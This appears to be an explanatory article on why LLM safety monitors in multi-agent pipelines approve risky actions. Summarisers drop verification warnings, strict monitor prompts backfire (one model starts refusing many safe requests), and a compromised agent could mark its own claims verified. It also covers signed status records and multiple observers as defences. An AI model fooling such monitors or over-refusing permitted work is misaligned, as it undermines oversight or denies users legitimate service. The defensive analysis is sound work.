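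A better summariser, Llama-3.1-8B, only partly solved this. It kept the wording of the warning 98% of the time, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of risky actions. The summaries often stated the authorization as a fact and added at the end that verification was "not available", so a reader could easily miss which claim the warning applied to.

Lost warnings don't explain every approval. Hu examined 15 risky notes per monitor in which the warning had disappeared, and in 11 of them the claim of authorization had disappeared too. Shorter, more confident wording may have had a separate effect. Most of the monitors were small open models, so the rates could be quite different for the larger models many companies use.

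### Why telling the monitor to be careful was unreliable

Hu tried to fix this by telling six open models, acting as monitors, that authorization counts only if someone has verified it. With this instruction, removing the mark no longer raised approval for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, but the effect of removing it grew for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama-3.1-8B began refusing many safe requests even when the note described their authorization as verified.

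Such an instruction can't restore information that an earlier step deleted. If a genuine approval and an invented one both reach the monitor as "refund approved", the monitor can only accept both or refuse both. A strict monitor would refuse both, and the shop's staff would have to review every refund by hand.

### Keeping the status beside the text

Hu recommends attaching the verification status to the claim as structured data that software can read directly, but didn't build such a system. In the shop, the gateway could create a small record with the claim, its status, its source and a hash of the original message, and compute one tag over all four. The summariser would shorten the text, while ordinary code passed the record along unchanged. Before paying, the payments agent's code would read the status from the record rather than from the summary.

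The record has to bypass the summariser, because a model can lose the status when it rewrites the message, even if the status is structured data. Hu also put the status in a JSON field and passed it through a summariser with the rest of the message. Qwen2.5-7B preserved the JSON status in at least 85% of cases, compared with 25% or less for ordinary prose. Llama-3.1-8B preserved it in every case in prose but in only 10% as JSON.

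The system also needs a rule for summaries that combine several claims. If "the parcel was damaged" is verified and "a manager approved" is not, an agent might still summarize them as "refund ready to pay". The safest rule is probably to give the combined claim the weaker status, in this case unverified.

A status field is only as reliable as whatever sets it. If the planning agent can mark its own claims "verified", a compromised agent will do so. PCM avoids this by having the receiver determine the status from evidence. The original signed message and its records can accompany the summary without taking up space in a model's context, because only the receiver's software needs to read them.

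Ghosh suggests showing the receiving model each claim with its PCM verdict as a label, such as "proven" or "the sender says", but that model may drop the label when it writes a summary for another agent. "The sender says" also resembles "requester-reported", the wording that did little to make Qwen2.5-14B cautious. The next agent should therefore check the evidence again rather than rely on the label.

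### When an authorised observer lies

The third remedy is to ask someone other than the sender. PCM already accepts reports from observers, such as a proxy that monitors which hosts an agent connects to. Ghosh also describes a system called Notarized Agents, in which, when an agent calls a service, the service signs a receipt for what the agent did. For order 81, the natural observer is the courier, whose delivery record could show whether the parcel arrived and in what condition.

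An observer can also be wrong or dishonest. PCM assumes that its observers report only what happened, so if an observer with a valid identity reports a connection that never took place, the receiver marks the false claim as proven. If the courier's driver broke the vase in order 92, the courier could save $300 by signing a record of "delivered undamaged", and the signature would be valid.

Using several observers helps if their errors are independent. Suppose each of three observers is wrong 5% of the time, and the shop accepts a report when at least two agree. The chance that two or more are wrong is

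3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

A single liar also can't decide the result, as long as the other two observers are honest and correct. More generally, a majority vote needs at least 2f + 1 observers to withstand f liars. But if all three observers copy the courier's database, the chance of an error stays at 5%, or whatever the database's error rate is. The two agents in the Agents of Chaos study made this mistake when they agreed after asking the same Discord account.

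For the vase, the shop could compare the courier's record with the customer's photograph and the warehouse's packing record. These come from parties with different interests, though the customer may gain from a false claim. Asking for all three might be reasonable for a $3,000 refund but would make little sense for a $5 one. No agreed standard exists for such decisions. According to Biometric Update's report from the Authenticate 2026 conference, the industry has ideas for delivering and tracing evidence about agents but is still working out what evidence to require and when.
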